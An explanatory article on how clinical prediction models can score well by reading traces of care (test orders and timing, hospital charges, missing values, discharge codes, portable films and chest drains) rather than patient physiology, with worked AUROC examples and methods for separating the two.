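# Healthcare-process signals: telling whether a model that predicts outcomes has read the patient or the care

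## How a model can beat an expert without seeing more disease

A clinical prediction model estimates a patient's chance of an outcome such as death within a month, a heart attack, or another hospital stay. Developers build one by giving a learning algorithm the records or images of many past patients, along with their outcomes, and the algorithm identifies which features are associated with the bad ones. Doctors have long done something similar with a handful of measurements and a points table. Newer models use whole electronic health records or raw X-ray images, and developers sometimes report that these models predict death better than doctors.

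Hospital data record what the staff did as well as how ill the patient was, and what staff do depends a great deal on how ill they think the patient is. If a worried doctor orders a blood test at four in the morning, a model can predict trouble from the order alone, and it will be right fairly often without using the test result. A model that beats an expert may therefore have found disease the doctors missed, or it may be relying on what the staff did.

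### Why developers train on outcomes

The obvious way to train a model on chest X-rays is to have radiologists label thousands of films ("pneumonia", "no pneumonia") and teach the model to reproduce the labels. Scoring the model against those labels can't show that it outperforms the radiologists who wrote them, because every disagreement counts as the model's error, even when the radiologist was wrong. Labels are also slow and expensive to produce, and radiologists often disagree with each other.

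Death avoids these problems. It is usually already recorded, nobody disputes it, and patients care about it more than about the correct label for a finding on a scan. Developers train and score an outcome-anchored model on what later happened to the patient, such as death, rather than on an expert's label. Researchers can then compare the model's and the expert's predictions with the same outcome, and the model can do better than the expert.

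Training on deaths instead of radiologists' labels has a drawback. A label describes what is on the film, whereas death also depends on whatever else was wrong with the patient and on everything that happened after the film, including treatment. Training on death therefore rewards any feature that correlates with dying, whether or not it has to do with the lungs.

The usual score for these comparisons is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen patient who died as higher risk than a randomly chosen patient who survived, with a tie counting as half. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.0. The AUROC depends only on the order of the patients, so the same order gets the same score whatever information the model used to produce it.

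A model can therefore achieve a higher AUROC than experts by using physiology, the care-process signal, or both. Physiology is the state of the patient's body, including disease, as measured by test values, vital signs or the anatomy in an image. The care-process signal is a trace of what the care system did (timing, orders, equipment, place) that helps predict the outcome. Most real models probably use some of both, so the claim "better than experts" is hard to judge from the score.

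### From the patient's body to the record

George Hripcsak and David Albers, who study medical records at Columbia University, gave this problem its standard description, the healthcare process model. They write that the electronic record "is not a direct reflection of the patient and physiology" but reflects the process of recording, with noise and feedback loops (quoted in Timmerman Report, *why learning from electronic health records is so appealing and so hard*, 2020). *Estimating summary statistics for electronic health record laboratory data* (Albers, Elhadad and colleagues, 2018) treats the data as the joint product of the patient's health and the care that intervenes and measures. That care speeds up when people get sick and slows down when they recover.

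A man arrives at an emergency department grey, sweating and in pain because part of his heart muscle is losing its blood supply. A doctor suspects a heart attack, but that judgement isn't in the data yet. The doctor then orders a test for troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases. The order adds a timestamped line to his record before anyone knows the result, and eventually a charge is attached to it. The result adds another line. The doctor treats him, and the treatment changes the state of his heart, which changes what the doctor thinks and orders next. This loop between his physiology and the doctor's judgement repeats until he goes home or dies, and developers train the model to predict that outcome.

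The troponin case comes from *Machine learning for patient risk stratification* (Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues, 2021). The paper points out that a model may learn that a heart attack is more likely when a doctor has ordered a troponin test. This is true, but the doctor who ordered the test already thought so. The paper describes such a model as looking over the clinician's shoulder.

To separate the two kinds of line, they define clinician-initiated data as records that exist because a clinician decided to act. These include non-routine test orders, prescriptions, diagnoses, referrals and consultations. Test results are excluded because they come from the patient's body, no matter who ordered the test. Routine orders are excluded too. If every patient on a ward has blood drawn at six in the morning, the order doesn't reflect a judgment about any one of them, whereas a doctor who orders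 the same test by hand in the middle of the night probably has a reason. The category is narrower than "care-process signal", which also covers information such as the hospital's name, which can help predict death but doesn't record a clinician's decision about the patient.

In *Biases in electronic health record data*, Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018) divide laboratory test data in much the same way, treating the value as a measure of the patient and the timing of the order as a marker of care. They found that timing predicted three-year survival better than the value did for 118 of 174 tests. They also note that the date beside a diabetes code is the day a physician made the diagnosis, which may be long after the disease began.

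Suppose a doctor suspects a condition with a poor prognosis, orders a test, and rules out the condition when the result is normal. A model that relies on the order rather than the result may keep reporting high risk, as Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues warn, until it receives data on the doctor's next steps. The doctor may take the warning seriously and start looking for a danger, even though the warning came only from the doctor's own earlier suspicion.

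### Four routes from care to outcome

Care can predict death because it reflects severity that the data do not otherwise record. A doctor at the bedside notices the patient's colour, how hard he is working to breathe and how he answers a question. Little of this is recorded as a number, but the decision it leads to is recorded. *Extracting Physician Group Intelligence from Electronic Health Records*, a study of how soon physicians repeat laboratory tests, argues that a test result measures one marker of health, while the decision to order the test draws on experience, the treatments available and information about the patient that may not be coded anywhere.

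Nurses leave the same kind of trace. Rossetti, Knaplund and colleagues (2021), in *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors*, describe CONCERN, a warning system that works largely from how often and at what hours nurses chart vital signs, add comments or withhold a scheduled drug, along with terms from their notes. It uses the fact that a nurse took a heart rate, but not the reading. The researchers put CONCERN into one statistical model with two established scores that use the vital signs themselves. A high CONCERN score was associated with 6.69 times the hazard (the moment-to-moment risk) of a bad event, compared with a low one. For the established scores, the figures were 1.74 and 1.59. Some of CONCERN's advantage surely reflects nurses' intuition. But the bad events included calls to the emergency response team and unplanned transfers to intensive care, which happen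 partly because staff are worried. To that extent, CONCERN uses signs of staff worry to predict actions that the same worry helps cause.

One of the stronger signals in CONCERN was a comment beside an oxygen reading. Nurses said they typically write one when they keep adjusting a patient's oxygen supply to hold the reading at normal. The comment is then the only sign that the patient needed more and more help to stay at that reading.

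That patient also illustrates how care changes the outcome through treatment. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues separate diagnosis from prognosis for this reason. What a doctor believes does not generally affect whether a man has a blocked artery, but it does affect whether he is alive next month, because a prognosis assumes that he will get a certain standard of care. A model trained on past patients learns the risk of death given the treatment that such patients usually got. If a hospital treats a dangerous condition quickly and well, patients who have it may die no more often than other patients, and the model will rate the condition as harmless. Treatments can also look harmful when they help. Doctors give drugs that raise blood pressure to people in shock, so in the raw data those drugs are associated with death even if they save lives. The data show only the net effect of the patients'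 severity, which strengthens that association, and the drugs' benefit, which weakens it.

Sisk, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Informative presence and observation in routine health data*, use "informative presence" to mean that the presence or absence of a measurement carries information about the patient's health, and "informative observation" to mean that the timing or frequency of measurements does. In their example, one patient has a single blood pressure reading, taken when the pressure was at its peak, and another has none because the pressure stayed normal and nobody saw a need to check. Many developers use this information deliberately. In 24 of the 36 methods papers that Sisk and colleagues reviewed, the model's inputs included an added indicator or summary of the measurement process.

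A doctor's suspicion can also enter the data by accident. A table needs a value in every cell, so analysts often fill the gaps with a code. *The Dark Matter of Clinical Data* (Shahin, Chaisutyakorn and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of lactate, a blood test that doctors order when they suspect sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection), with −1 standing for "not tested". The "lactate" column then also reflects whether a doctor suspected sepsis, so it can predict death even if the measured values add nothing.

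Shahin and colleagues prove that when the decision to order a test depends on the quantity being tested, a single dataset is not enough to determine how much of a prediction comes from the value and how much from the order. This is because nobody knows the lactate of the patients who went untested. In one of their toy cases, two populations agree on everything an analyst could observe, but the true level and the order together carry 0.247 bits of information about the outcome in one population and 0.556 bits in the other (a bit is the information gained from one fair coin toss). Collecting data on more patients would not resolve the difference, though testing everyone would help with this part of the problem.

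Finally, care can leave site markers, which are features that reveal the hospital, department or scanner an image or record came from. A model that picks one up can factor that place's death rate into its estimate. Shahin and colleagues note that a hospital affects the record both through who its patients are and through how its staff manage them. The same act can also be more informative in some places than in others. A troponin order is a strong hint where doctors order the test on suspicion, but close to worthless where the front desk orders it for everybody with chest pain. This is why Sisk and colleagues caution that models built on measurement patterns may not transfer to a setting with different protocols.

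### A worked example with 5,000 chest films

A portable film is a chest radiograph that staff take at the bedside with a mobile machine, usually because the patient cannot stand for an upright one. Patients who cannot stand tend to be sicker, so portable films are associated with death even though they do not cause it. This is confounding, in which a third factor, here how ill the patient is, affects both of the variables being compared.

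In an invented example, a hospital has portable films of 1,000 patients, 200 of whom died, and upright films of 4,000 other patients, 80 of whom died. A model reports only whether a film is portable or upright, and "portable" counts as a prediction of death. Its sensitivity, the share of deaths it flags, is 200 out of 280, or 71%. Its specificity, the share of survivors it leaves unflagged, is 3,920 out of 4,720, or 83%. For a model with only two possible outputs, the AUROC is the average of sensitivity and specificity, here 0.77.

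Now a radiologist scores the same films for risk of death and gets an AUROC of 0.65 among the portable films and 0.65 among the upright ones. Assume also that the patients who died got the same spread of scores on both film types, and likewise the survivors. Then the radiologist's overall AUROC is 0.65 too. (Real portable films tend to show sicker people, so a real radiologist's overall figure would probably be higher. The assumption keeps the arithmetic clean.)

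| | Portable films | Upright films | All films |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,000 | 4,000 | 5,000 |
| Deaths | 200 | 80 | 280 |
| AUROC of the "portable" model | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| AUROC of the radiologist | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 |

The model beats the expert by 0.12 overall but loses by 0.15 within each film type, where it gives everyone the same answer and every comparison is a tie. The overall score compares each patient who died with each one who survived, which makes 280 × 4,720 pairs, or about 1.32 million. In 59% of them, the patient who died had a portable film and the survivor an upright one, and the model gets all of these right. In 5% the reverse is true, and the model gets them all wrong. The remaining 36% compare two patients with the same kind of film. So nearly two thirds of the pairs behind the overall score compare people whom the hospital had already sorted by how ill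 they looked.

No developer would set out to build this model, but a neural network can end up containing it. Film type is then a shortcut, meaning a feature that predicts the label in the data at hand but is not what the model is meant to detect. The more realistic and more awkward case is a network that uses the shortcut and also reads lungs, though not very well. Suppose it ranks every portable film above every upright one, and orders the films within each type with an AUROC of 0.60. Its overall AUROC is 0.81, which is 0.16 higher than the radiologist's, even though it is worse than the radiologist at reading films of either type. If the radiologist's scores were ranked the same way, with portable films first and the radiologist's own order within each type, their AUROC would be 0.83.

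The model's advantage is also fragile. If the hospital bought more mobile machines and X-rayed every patient at the bedside, the "portable" model would drop from 0.77 to 0.50, even though the same patients would die of the same diseases.

When a model outperforms experts at predicting death, we should ask whether it would still do so if care were held fixed. In the example, this only requires comparing patients within a film type, but real care varies in many more ways. Two patients with portable films may still differ in the tubes in their chests, the ward they are on and the hour of the film, and a model can use any of these. Some researchers therefore build matched test sets, in which patients who died and patients who survived have similar care variables. Holding care fixed also discards real differences in illness. Patients who cannot stand are sicker on average than patients who can,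 and a comparison within film type gives a model no credit for telling the two groups apart, even if it did so entirely from their lungs.

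## Predicting death from orders, timing and charges alone

The simplest way to find out how well care predicts an outcome is to train a care-only model, which gets orders, timing, charges or the setting but no measurements of the patient's body. The developer trains it to predict the same outcome as the full model and compares the two AUROCs. If the care-only model scores 0.60 and the full model 0.90, most of the full model's performance must come from something other than those care records. If the care-only model scores 0.88, the developer can't yet claim that the full model has found anything the staff missed.

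Agniel, Kohane and Weber ran a version of this test on one kind of blood test at a time, and Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues ran another version on hospital bills.

### The time of a blood test against its result

Agniel and colleagues studied the records of 669,452 patients, nearly everyone up to the age of 89 who visited either of two large Boston hospitals in the year from July 2005. The outcome was whether the record listed the patient as alive three years after that year ended. They used the 272 types of laboratory test, excluding HIV tests, that had numeric results and at least 1,000 patients. For each patient and type of test, they picked one result from the year at random, which gave 8.9 million results in all.

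The first analysis used only whether a patient had had a given test. After adjustment for age, sex and race, having the test was associated with survival for 233 of the 272 tests. For 211 of these tests, patients who had the test were more likely to die. For the other 22, they were less likely to die. Those 22 included cholesterol tests and the prostate cancer test PSA, which the two hospitals typically ordered at routine check-ups. Whether an order is associated with a higher or lower risk of death depends on why doctors order that test.

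The study's worked example is the white blood cell count, which often rises with infection and can fall when the bone marrow fails. Of the 227,505 patients who had one, 92.9% survived, compared with 95.0% of the whole cohort. Survival was 94.3% after a normal count, 86.7% after a low one and 87.9% after a high one, but the timing of the test could cancel out or even reverse these differences.

| Normal count at a worrying time | Survived | Abnormal count at an ordinary time | Survived |
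|---|---|---|---|
| 4 am | 85.4% | 4 pm | low 93.0%, high 91.4% |
| Sunday | 87.8% | Wednesday | low 87.4%, high 88.8% |
| Less than a day after the last count | 78.9% | At least a year after the last count | low 97.4%, high 95.3% |

These rates are not adjusted for age. Doctors rarely order a white cell count in the middle of the night, on a weekend or a few hours after the last one unless they think the patient is sick, and they are often right.

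For the main experiment, the researchers fitted several regression models to each type of test. Every model included age, sex and race. One added the result and the laboratory's flag for a high or low value, another added the hour and weekday of the order, and a third added all of these. For patients who had already had the same test, the researchers also fitted versions that included the earlier test and the hours between the two.

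The paper's best-known figure, 68%, comes from the model versions that used two consecutive tests, which the researchers fitted for 210 types of test. For 36 types, neither the results nor the timing improved on predictions from age, sex and race. Timing predicted survival better than the results did for 118 of the remaining 174, which is 68% of those types and 56% of all 210. The figure is a share of test types, so it doesn't measure how much of the information timing carried or how large its lead was.

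Much of that lead came from the gap between tests, which was the best single predictor for 76 of the 210 types. The value was best for 56 and the hour for 47. With only one test per patient, there is no gap to use, and the value and the hour do about equally well. Among 248 types of test, the value was the best single variable for 43% and the hour for 42%. It would therefore be wrong to assume that timing predicts better than results in a model that uses a single set of blood tests.

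In the two-test models, timing was the better predictor for tests that hospitals run constantly, such as sodium, potassium, creatinine and glucose, while the results were better for lactate, troponin, albumin and haemoglobin. For lactate and troponin, a possible reason is that doctors order them mostly when they suspect a problem, so the order doesn't help distinguish between patients who have the test. When Agniel and colleagues repeated the analysis with readmission within 30 days as the outcome, timing was the better predictor for 56 of 70 tests.

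The researchers found that care setting explained some, but not all, of the association between the hour of a blood draw and survival. People who have blood drawn at 4 am are much more likely to be inpatients, and inpatients die more often than people who attend a clinic in the afternoon. A model that covers only inpatients can't use this difference, so the Boston figures probably overstate how much timing would help such a model.

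Agniel and colleagues also kept their models simple so that they could compare the two kinds of variable on equal terms. But a single white cell count is a poor summary of a patient's physiology. A serious model would use dozens of results along with diagnoses, drugs and smoking history, and the study can't show whether the hour of an order would still matter much in such a model. The hour may also reflect more than care, since some test values rise and fall over the day for biological reasons. Finally, the researchers pooled data from two hospitals whose habits may differ, and the data were already about a decade old.

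### First-day hospital bills

Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues tested care data on a far larger scale and with a much stronger model. They used charge details, the itemised list from which a hospital prepares its bill. In their example, one heart-attack patient's first day includes an electrocardiogram, two troponin tests, two blood cultures, aspirin, heparin, furosemide and a bed with a heart monitor. The list contains no test results, but a doctor could probably guess the diagnosis from it.

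The data covered 42.9 million hospital stays of more than one day at 973 American hospitals between 2013 and 2018, but included no test results, vital signs or notes. The researchers trained a neural network on the charges from the first calendar day, along with each patient's age, sex, race, marital status, insurance and circumstances of admission. They compared its AUROC with the best that another group had published for models built on full records, including notes.

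| Outcome | First-day charges | Published full-record models | Pairs ranked wrongly (charges / full record) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 0.89 | 0.95 | 11% / 5% |
| Readmission within 30 days | 0.71 | 0.77 | 29% / 23% |
| Stay of a week or more | 0.82 | 0.86 | 18% / 14% |

Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues describe the charges model as only modestly worse, and conclude that models with similar scores may get them from what doctors already suspected. They want developers to beat these figures before claiming that a model can guide decisions about individual patients, which seems reasonable. "Modestly" is more debatable for death, though, because the charges model ranked the wrong patient as higher risk more than twice as often as the full-record model did (the table's last column, which is one minus the AUROC).

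Part of the 0.89 comes from patients' demographics and how they were admitted, rather than from doctors' decisions. The researchers also trained simpler models on these details alone, which captured most of the signal. An 85-year-old admitted as an emergency is at higher risk of dying than a 30-year-old admitted for a planned operation, whatever their doctors order.

They then trained a model only on heart-attack patients and compared it with the general model on heart-attack admissions from 2018. The specialised model did better, even though the general one had trained on far more patients. They attribute this to the same action meaning different things in different contexts. For instance, a second troponin test is routine after a heart attack, but after a hip operation it suggests that clinicians are worried, and a model trained on everyone has to learn to distinguish the two cases.

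This is plausible, but the experiment had no matching arm with test results. A model built on physiology might also do better if it concentrated on one disease, and then we could learn little about care in particular from the subgroup result. The researchers also selected the heart-attack patients by billing category. They acknowledge that a hospital would need to identify such a group in advance to know which model to use.

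### Why a close score is not a breakdown

For death, the charges model scored 0.39 above chance (0.5) and the full-record model scored 0.45 above it. The first margin is 87% of the second, but the data don't support concluding that 87% of what the full-record model does is copy the doctors.

The two models used data from different patients. The charges model had data on less of each patient's first day (half an hour, for someone who arrived at 11:30 pm) and no reliable order of events within that day. It also had to cover 973 hospitals at once, whereas the other group tuned its models to each of two hospitals. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues stress these handicaps, which imply that a fair comparison would be even closer. But the charges model also drew on about 200 times as many patients, which should have helped it, and nobody knows the net effect.

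Charges also contain indirect information about physiology. Doctors give furosemide to drain excess fluid, often from the lungs of someone with a failing heart, so a charge for furosemide is evidence of excess fluid. It also records a treatment that may itself change whether the patient survives. A care-only model built on charges therefore uses no measurements directly, but it uses many of the doctors' responses to them.

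The more basic problem is that two data sources can carry the same information. Suppose a care-only model and a physiology-only model each have an AUROC of 0.85. Assume for simplicity that each model's scores are normally distributed with the same standard deviation among patients who died and those who survived. The AUROC is then Φ(d/√2), where d is the distance between the two groups' average scores in standard deviations and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Combining the two models' scores multiplies d by √(2/(1 + r)), where r is the correlation between the scores within each group.

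If the two models make unrelated errors, r is 0 and the combination scores 0.93. If doctors mostly respond to the same signs that the physiology model uses, r might be 0.8, and the combination scores only 0.86. In that case, adding physiology to the care-only model gains 0.01, and so does adding care to the physiology-only model. Whichever is added second will therefore seem to hardly matter.

If a model given only care records scores close to the full model, those records are enough to achieve most of the full model's performance. This doesn't show that the full model relied on them, because it could have produced much the same ranking from blood results.

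### Both kinds of data on the same patients

It is better to run both models on the same patients, and researchers did this in several ways in 2026. Hendel (2026), in *Auditing Identity and Timing Signals in Operational Logs*, started with a model that used only care data, predicting sepsis within 12 hours from the hour of the stay and the number of recent measurements. It scored 0.761, and adding clinical values raised the score by only 0.018.

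Pike (2026), in *Physiological Trajectories and Observation Patterns in ICU Mortality Prediction*, worked in the opposite order. The models predicted death in hospital from the first 48 hours of an intensive care stay. Pike trained them on 7,762 patients and tested them on 21,682 later patients at the same hospital. A model that relied mainly on the latest value of each measurement scored 0.849. Adding summaries of how the values had changed, how bad they had been and how much they varied raised the score to 0.870. Adding how often and when staff took the measurements raised it to 0.876.

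Adding values to care data improved prediction little in one study, as did adding care data to values in the other. The studies had different outcomes and patients, so the two gains aren't directly comparable, but small gains are to be expected if the two sources overlap heavily. Pike's division between the two is also imperfect, because a trend requires at least two measurements and somebody has to decide to take the second. The small gain from observation patterns disappeared when Pike applied the models to other hospitals, where adding the patterns changed the score from 0.819 to 0.818.

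*Tokenization Tradeoffs in Structured EHR Foundation Models* (Guo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports a related experiment with a foundation model trained on whole health records. Such a model first learns to predict the next event in a patient's record, and researchers then fit a small model on top of it for each task. Guo, Lee and colleagues trained theirs on two million patients at a children's hospital in Toronto and tested it on 74 tasks.

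They varied what the records contained. The most basic version had only event codes, such as "glucose test", without the results. Adding measured values raised the average AUROC by 0.009, a very small gain for a model with access to the entire record. Adding time stamps for the steps of the hospital's workflow (when someone ordered a test, collected the sample and reported the result) raised it by 0.007, and adding both raised it by 0.013.

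The basic version's codes included diagnoses, so it wasn't a pure care-only model. Only three of the 74 tasks were outcomes such as death or readmission. Another 44 were abnormal laboratory results, which can only appear if somebody orders the test. The remaining 27 were things the hospital does, such as scans, drugs and transfusions, which care records would be expected to predict. The workflow time stamps made no consistent difference to predictions of death. In the main experiment, the score fell from 0.946 to 0.939 with one way of encoding events and rose from 0.940 to 0.941 with another.

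Guo and colleagues also found that the gain from values depended on the format. The gain of 0.009 appeared when a test and its result formed a single item, such as "glucose, top tenth". When the result followed as a separate item, the values added nothing, because the model didn't learn to use the same information in that format. A model may extract much less from physiological measurements than they contain, so a small gain from adding them to a care-only model doesn't establish that they contain little extra information.

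### Missing values as a signal

A missing test result can be as informative as a recorded one, which researchers call informative missingness. In *Prediction of 90-day mortality in older patients after discharge*, a study of older people who visited an emergency department, 158 of 965 patients with low haemoglobin died within 90 days (16%), compared with 147 of 1,458 with a normal result (10%) and 37 of 831 who had no haemoglobin test (4%). Sodium followed the same pattern, with a hazard of death among untested patients 0.36 times that of patients with a normal result. These comparisons don't adjust for anything, but the likely reason is that patients are fairly well when their doctor sees no need for a blood test.

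Sicker patients also accumulate more data. Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014), in *Hidden in plain sight*, compared 10,000 patients who had had an anaesthetic, using anaesthetists' standard rating of overall health. Patients in class 4, who have severe disease, had 5.05 times as many days with laboratory results as the healthy patients in class 1, and 6.85 times as many days with medication orders. Researchers who exclude patients with "insufficient data" therefore exclude mostly healthy people.

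Storing untested patients as −1 puts the doctor's decision not to order the test into the value column, and Shahin and colleagues show that the alternatives don't separate the value from the order either. Dropping the untested patients removes the decision from the data, but leaves no one to compare the tested patients with. Filling the gaps with plausible values hides the decision only if those values have the same distribution as the real ones. If an analyst gives every untested patient the average lactate, for example, thousands of patients will have the same lactate, and a model can use that number to identify them.

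Flags for missing values don't always improve predictions. *Comparing methods for handling missing data in electronic health records* (2025) predicted bloodstream infections from central lines (tubes into a large vein) at a Belgian hospital. Three ways of handling missing data performed similarly with or without the flags. The paper also warns that using the flags assumes recording habits stay stable. If managers start judging nurses on whether they tick a box for each routine check, nurses will tick it for every patient, and the flag will no longer distinguish one patient from another.

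Pike tested this kind of fragility directly by deleting measurements from the records and rerunning the trained models. Only the records changed, not the patients or their outcomes. Deleting the last 12 hours of measurements increased log loss (a penalty for putting a low probability on what actually happened) more than deleting the same number at random. The difference was 0.007 for the model with values and trends and 0.032 for the model that also used observation patterns. When observations became scarcer throughout the records, using their patterns no longer improved predictions, but retraining on equally sparse records restored the advantage.

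### Discharge codes that give away the answer

A model can legitimately use a lactate test order placed an hour before its prediction, even if the order mostly reflects what a doctor already thinks. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (Yang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this from data leakage, in which a model uses information that nobody would have had at the time. Checks for leakage will not find a dependence on clinical judgement, because the order was recorded before the prediction.

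Diagnosis codes are the most common source of leakage in models that predict death in hospital. Staff assign these codes for billing and finalise them after the patient has left or died. In *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*, Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained three standard models on only the codes from 422,534 admissions in MIMIC-IV, a public database from a Boston hospital. The models "predicted" death during the same admission with AUROCs between 0.971 and 0.976, higher than published models that used much more of the record from the same database.

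This is because the codes with the most weight included cardiac arrest, brain death, do-not-resuscitate status and an encounter for palliative care. More surprisingly, one model's list also included a superficial injury to the cornea. Ramadan and colleagues suggest that staff tend to document such a minor injury when the patient is otherwise stable, which would make the code a care-process signal, but they didn't test this.

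They also reviewed 100 prediction studies that used MIMIC-IV or its predecessor, starting with the most cited per year. Of the 92 that predicted an outcome within the same admission, 37 used diagnosis codes as inputs. The documentation of both databases warns against doing this. The review doesn't show how much the codes inflated each study's score, and it covers only these two databases, so the rate could differ elsewhere.

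Dates in the record don't reliably show what information was available at the time of prediction. American hospitals flag conditions that were present on admission, but the flag doesn't reliably identify codes that are safe to use, because staff add it after they have assigned the codes. Ramadan and colleagues recommend using the time when the system stored each item and publishing a short statement of when each kind of variable became available.

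*EHR2Trace* (2026) examined the same issue by using code counts from 131,007 MIMIC-IV patients to predict death by the day after discharge. One version of the records kept only the codes available at the time of prediction, and another included backdated ones. Models did worse when they were trained on one version and tested on the other, in either direction. A model trained without backdated codes scored 0.721 at six hours when tested on histories that included them. If a hospital gets the dates wrong, even a properly trained model can therefore make worse predictions.

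Leaked discharge codes would also invalidate a care-only comparison. A care-only model with access to them might score 0.97, leaving almost no room for physiology to improve the score, so the full model would wrongly appear worthless.

### Running the test

Before training a model, the developer should fix the moment of prediction and count only outcomes that come after it. Otherwise, as Shahin and colleagues point out, a patient who dies before anyone can draw blood has no lactate result, so a missing lactate result would predict death for a reason unrelated to a doctor's judgement.

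The next step is to sort the inputs, and column names aren't enough to do this. Yang and colleagues recommend establishing whether each input came from routine monitoring, a protocol or a suspicion, and when staff could see it. An invented example shows how this might work.

| Input | Why it exists | Where it belongs |
|---|---|---|
| Age and sex | Every patient has them | All models, including a baseline with nothing else |
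| Potassium result from the 6 am blood round | Routine | Physiology |
| Lactate result from a 3 am order | Suspicion | Value with physiology; order and time with care |
| Number of heart-rate readings in six hours | Ward protocol or worry | Care |
| Charge for heparin | Treatment decision | Care |
| Diagnosis code from discharge | Billing, after the stay | Nowhere |

The developer then trains the baseline, the care-only model and the full model on the same patients, with the same algorithm and the same effort at tuning, because a poorly built care-only model would make the full model look better by comparison. The test patients must also be absent from the training data. Hendel predicted death in 12,000 intensive care stays and found that filling gaps with a patient's last known value seemed to raise the AUROC by 0.150 when hours from the same patient appeared in both training and test data.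 When the two sets contained different patients, the improvement was 0.068. Repeated values make a patient's records easy to match, so a model can do well by linking test records to training records from the same patient.

It makes sense to start from care and add physiology, because a model can include an order without its result, while including a result always reveals that someone ordered the test. The best measurements to add first are those that nearly every patient gets, such as the standard blood count on admission. Shahin and colleagues note that these involve no decision about whom to test, so the choice of whom to test can't explain any gain in the score. Values from selective tests can follow. The developer should report each gain with an interval, drawing the same random samples of test patients for every model so that sampling luck affects them all equally.

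Suppose the baseline scores 0.70, the care-only model 0.87 and the full model 0.89. The developer can say that, for these patients and this algorithm, adding measurements to the care records raised the score by 0.02. This doesn't mean that only 0.02 of the model's performance comes from disease, because the sources overlap and the algorithm may make poor use of the measured values. It would also be wrong to advertise the 0.89 as evidence that the model finds illness before doctors do, since the care-only model scores 0.87. If the care-only model had scored 0.75 instead, the measurements would clearly be adding information that the staff's actions hadn't yet shown, although doctors with the same results might have reached the same conclusion.

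As a shortcut, some developers delete the order columns from the full model and see how far its score falls. Yang and colleagues warn that a single deletion can't establish how much clinical judgement contributed. Clinicians' suspicion also determines which measurements exist, so much of it remains in the data after the orders are removed.

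## Finding care signals inside an image: portable films and support devices

When the data is in a table, a developer can remove the columns that record test orders. In an X-ray, the breathing tube, the patient's posture and the lungs are all in one grid of pixels, and the neural network gets the whole grid. The developer has to work out which features of the film come from care, and then whether the model uses them.

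### How care gets into a chest film

For a standard chest film, the patient stands with their chest against the detector and the beam passes from back to front. This is the posteroanterior (PA) view. If the patient can't stand, staff put the detector behind the patient's back and the beam passes from front to back, which gives the anteroposterior (AP) view. Portable films are almost always AP.

The two views of the same patient look different. The heart lies towards the front of the chest, so in an AP film it is further from the detector and casts a bigger shadow. *Using Artificial Intelligence to Establish Chest X-Ray Image Recognition Model* puts the enlargement, relative to the space around the heart, at 15–20%. It also mentions a raised diaphragm, skin folds and shoulder blades that block part of the view. A network can use any of these to recognise an AP film without a label.

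*Projection-Related Bias in the Detection of Thoracic Abnormalities* compared the two views across 112,104 films from ChestX-ray14, a public collection from the US National Institutes of Health. After adjustment for age and sex, AP films had higher odds of nearly every abnormal label examined, and more than three times the odds of consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or pus). Much of this difference probably reflects real illness, but some of the "enlarged hearts" probably only look enlarged because of the AP view, and the comparison can't separate the two effects.

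Film type is only one of several traces of care in an image, and they don't all mean the same thing.

| Trace in the image | What it mostly reflects |
|---|---|
| AP or portable film | Severity, but habit on a ward that X-rays everyone in bed |
| Slumped posture, chin over the ribs | Severity and frailty, and partly how staff positioned the patient |
| Breathing tube, central line | Severity, and treatment already under way |
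| Chest drain | Treatment already given |
| Pacemaker | Treatment already given, perhaps years ago |
| "L" or "R" marker (laterality token) | Habit of the hospital or radiographer |
| Pen marks around a mole | A doctor's suspicion, or the clinic's habit |

Signals that come from a site's habits are the easiest to judge. The style of the letter "L" in the corner of a film has nothing to do with the patient's illness, so a model that uses it is using a site marker. A breathing tube is harder to judge. It is good evidence that the patient is very ill, but doctors had already reached that conclusion when they put it in.

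Some traces are invisible to people, so a list of tubes and markers will never be complete. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) cites earlier work in which networks predicted patients' race from medical images where human experts could see no sign of it.

The date of an image can also be a problem when the outcome is death. *Pitfalls of Administrative Censoring in Survival Models with Time-Indexed Inputs* (2026) points out that a model may be able to recover the date from the input, and the date determines how long researchers could follow the patient before the study closed. For example, if a hospital replaced its scanners in 2019, patients imaged on the new scanners would have less follow-up and so fewer recorded deaths. If the analysis doesn't properly account for this difference, the model could learn to associate the look of the new scanners'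 films with a lower risk of death.

### Studies in which the label is a diagnosis

The best-known experiments on care signals in chest films don't involve death at all. The models in them were trying to detect a disease.

*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examines pneumothorax, a collapse of the lung caused by air getting between it and the chest wall. Doctors usually treat it with a chest drain, which shows up clearly on the next film. A radiologist on the team reviewed the errors of a network trained on ChestX-ray14 and noticed that many of the cases it missed had no drain. He then labelled every pneumothorax film in the test set for drains and found that 80% had one.

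The network's AUROC for pneumothorax was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without. Doctors have already found and treated the cases with drains. The network therefore did worst on the patients for whom detection mattered most, because an untreated pneumothorax can kill.

The gap doesn't prove that the network relied on drains, since cases with and without them may differ in other ways, such as the size of the air pocket. But other datasets show a similar pattern. *Pneumothorax and chest tube classification on chest x-rays* (2020) cites an evaluation in which more than 70% of pneumothorax cases had chest tubes and sensitivity fell by 13.2% on films without them. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) reports that performance dropped on two public collections when the researchers excluded films with drains.

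*AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020) examined models in which the problem came from how researchers had assembled the data. Early in the pandemic, many teams took their positive films from one source and their negative films from another. DeGrave and colleagues rebuilt a dataset of this kind, with 408 positive films from journal figures and websites and 112,120 negative films from a single American hospital. Any feature that distinguished the two sources also distinguished positive films from negative ones.

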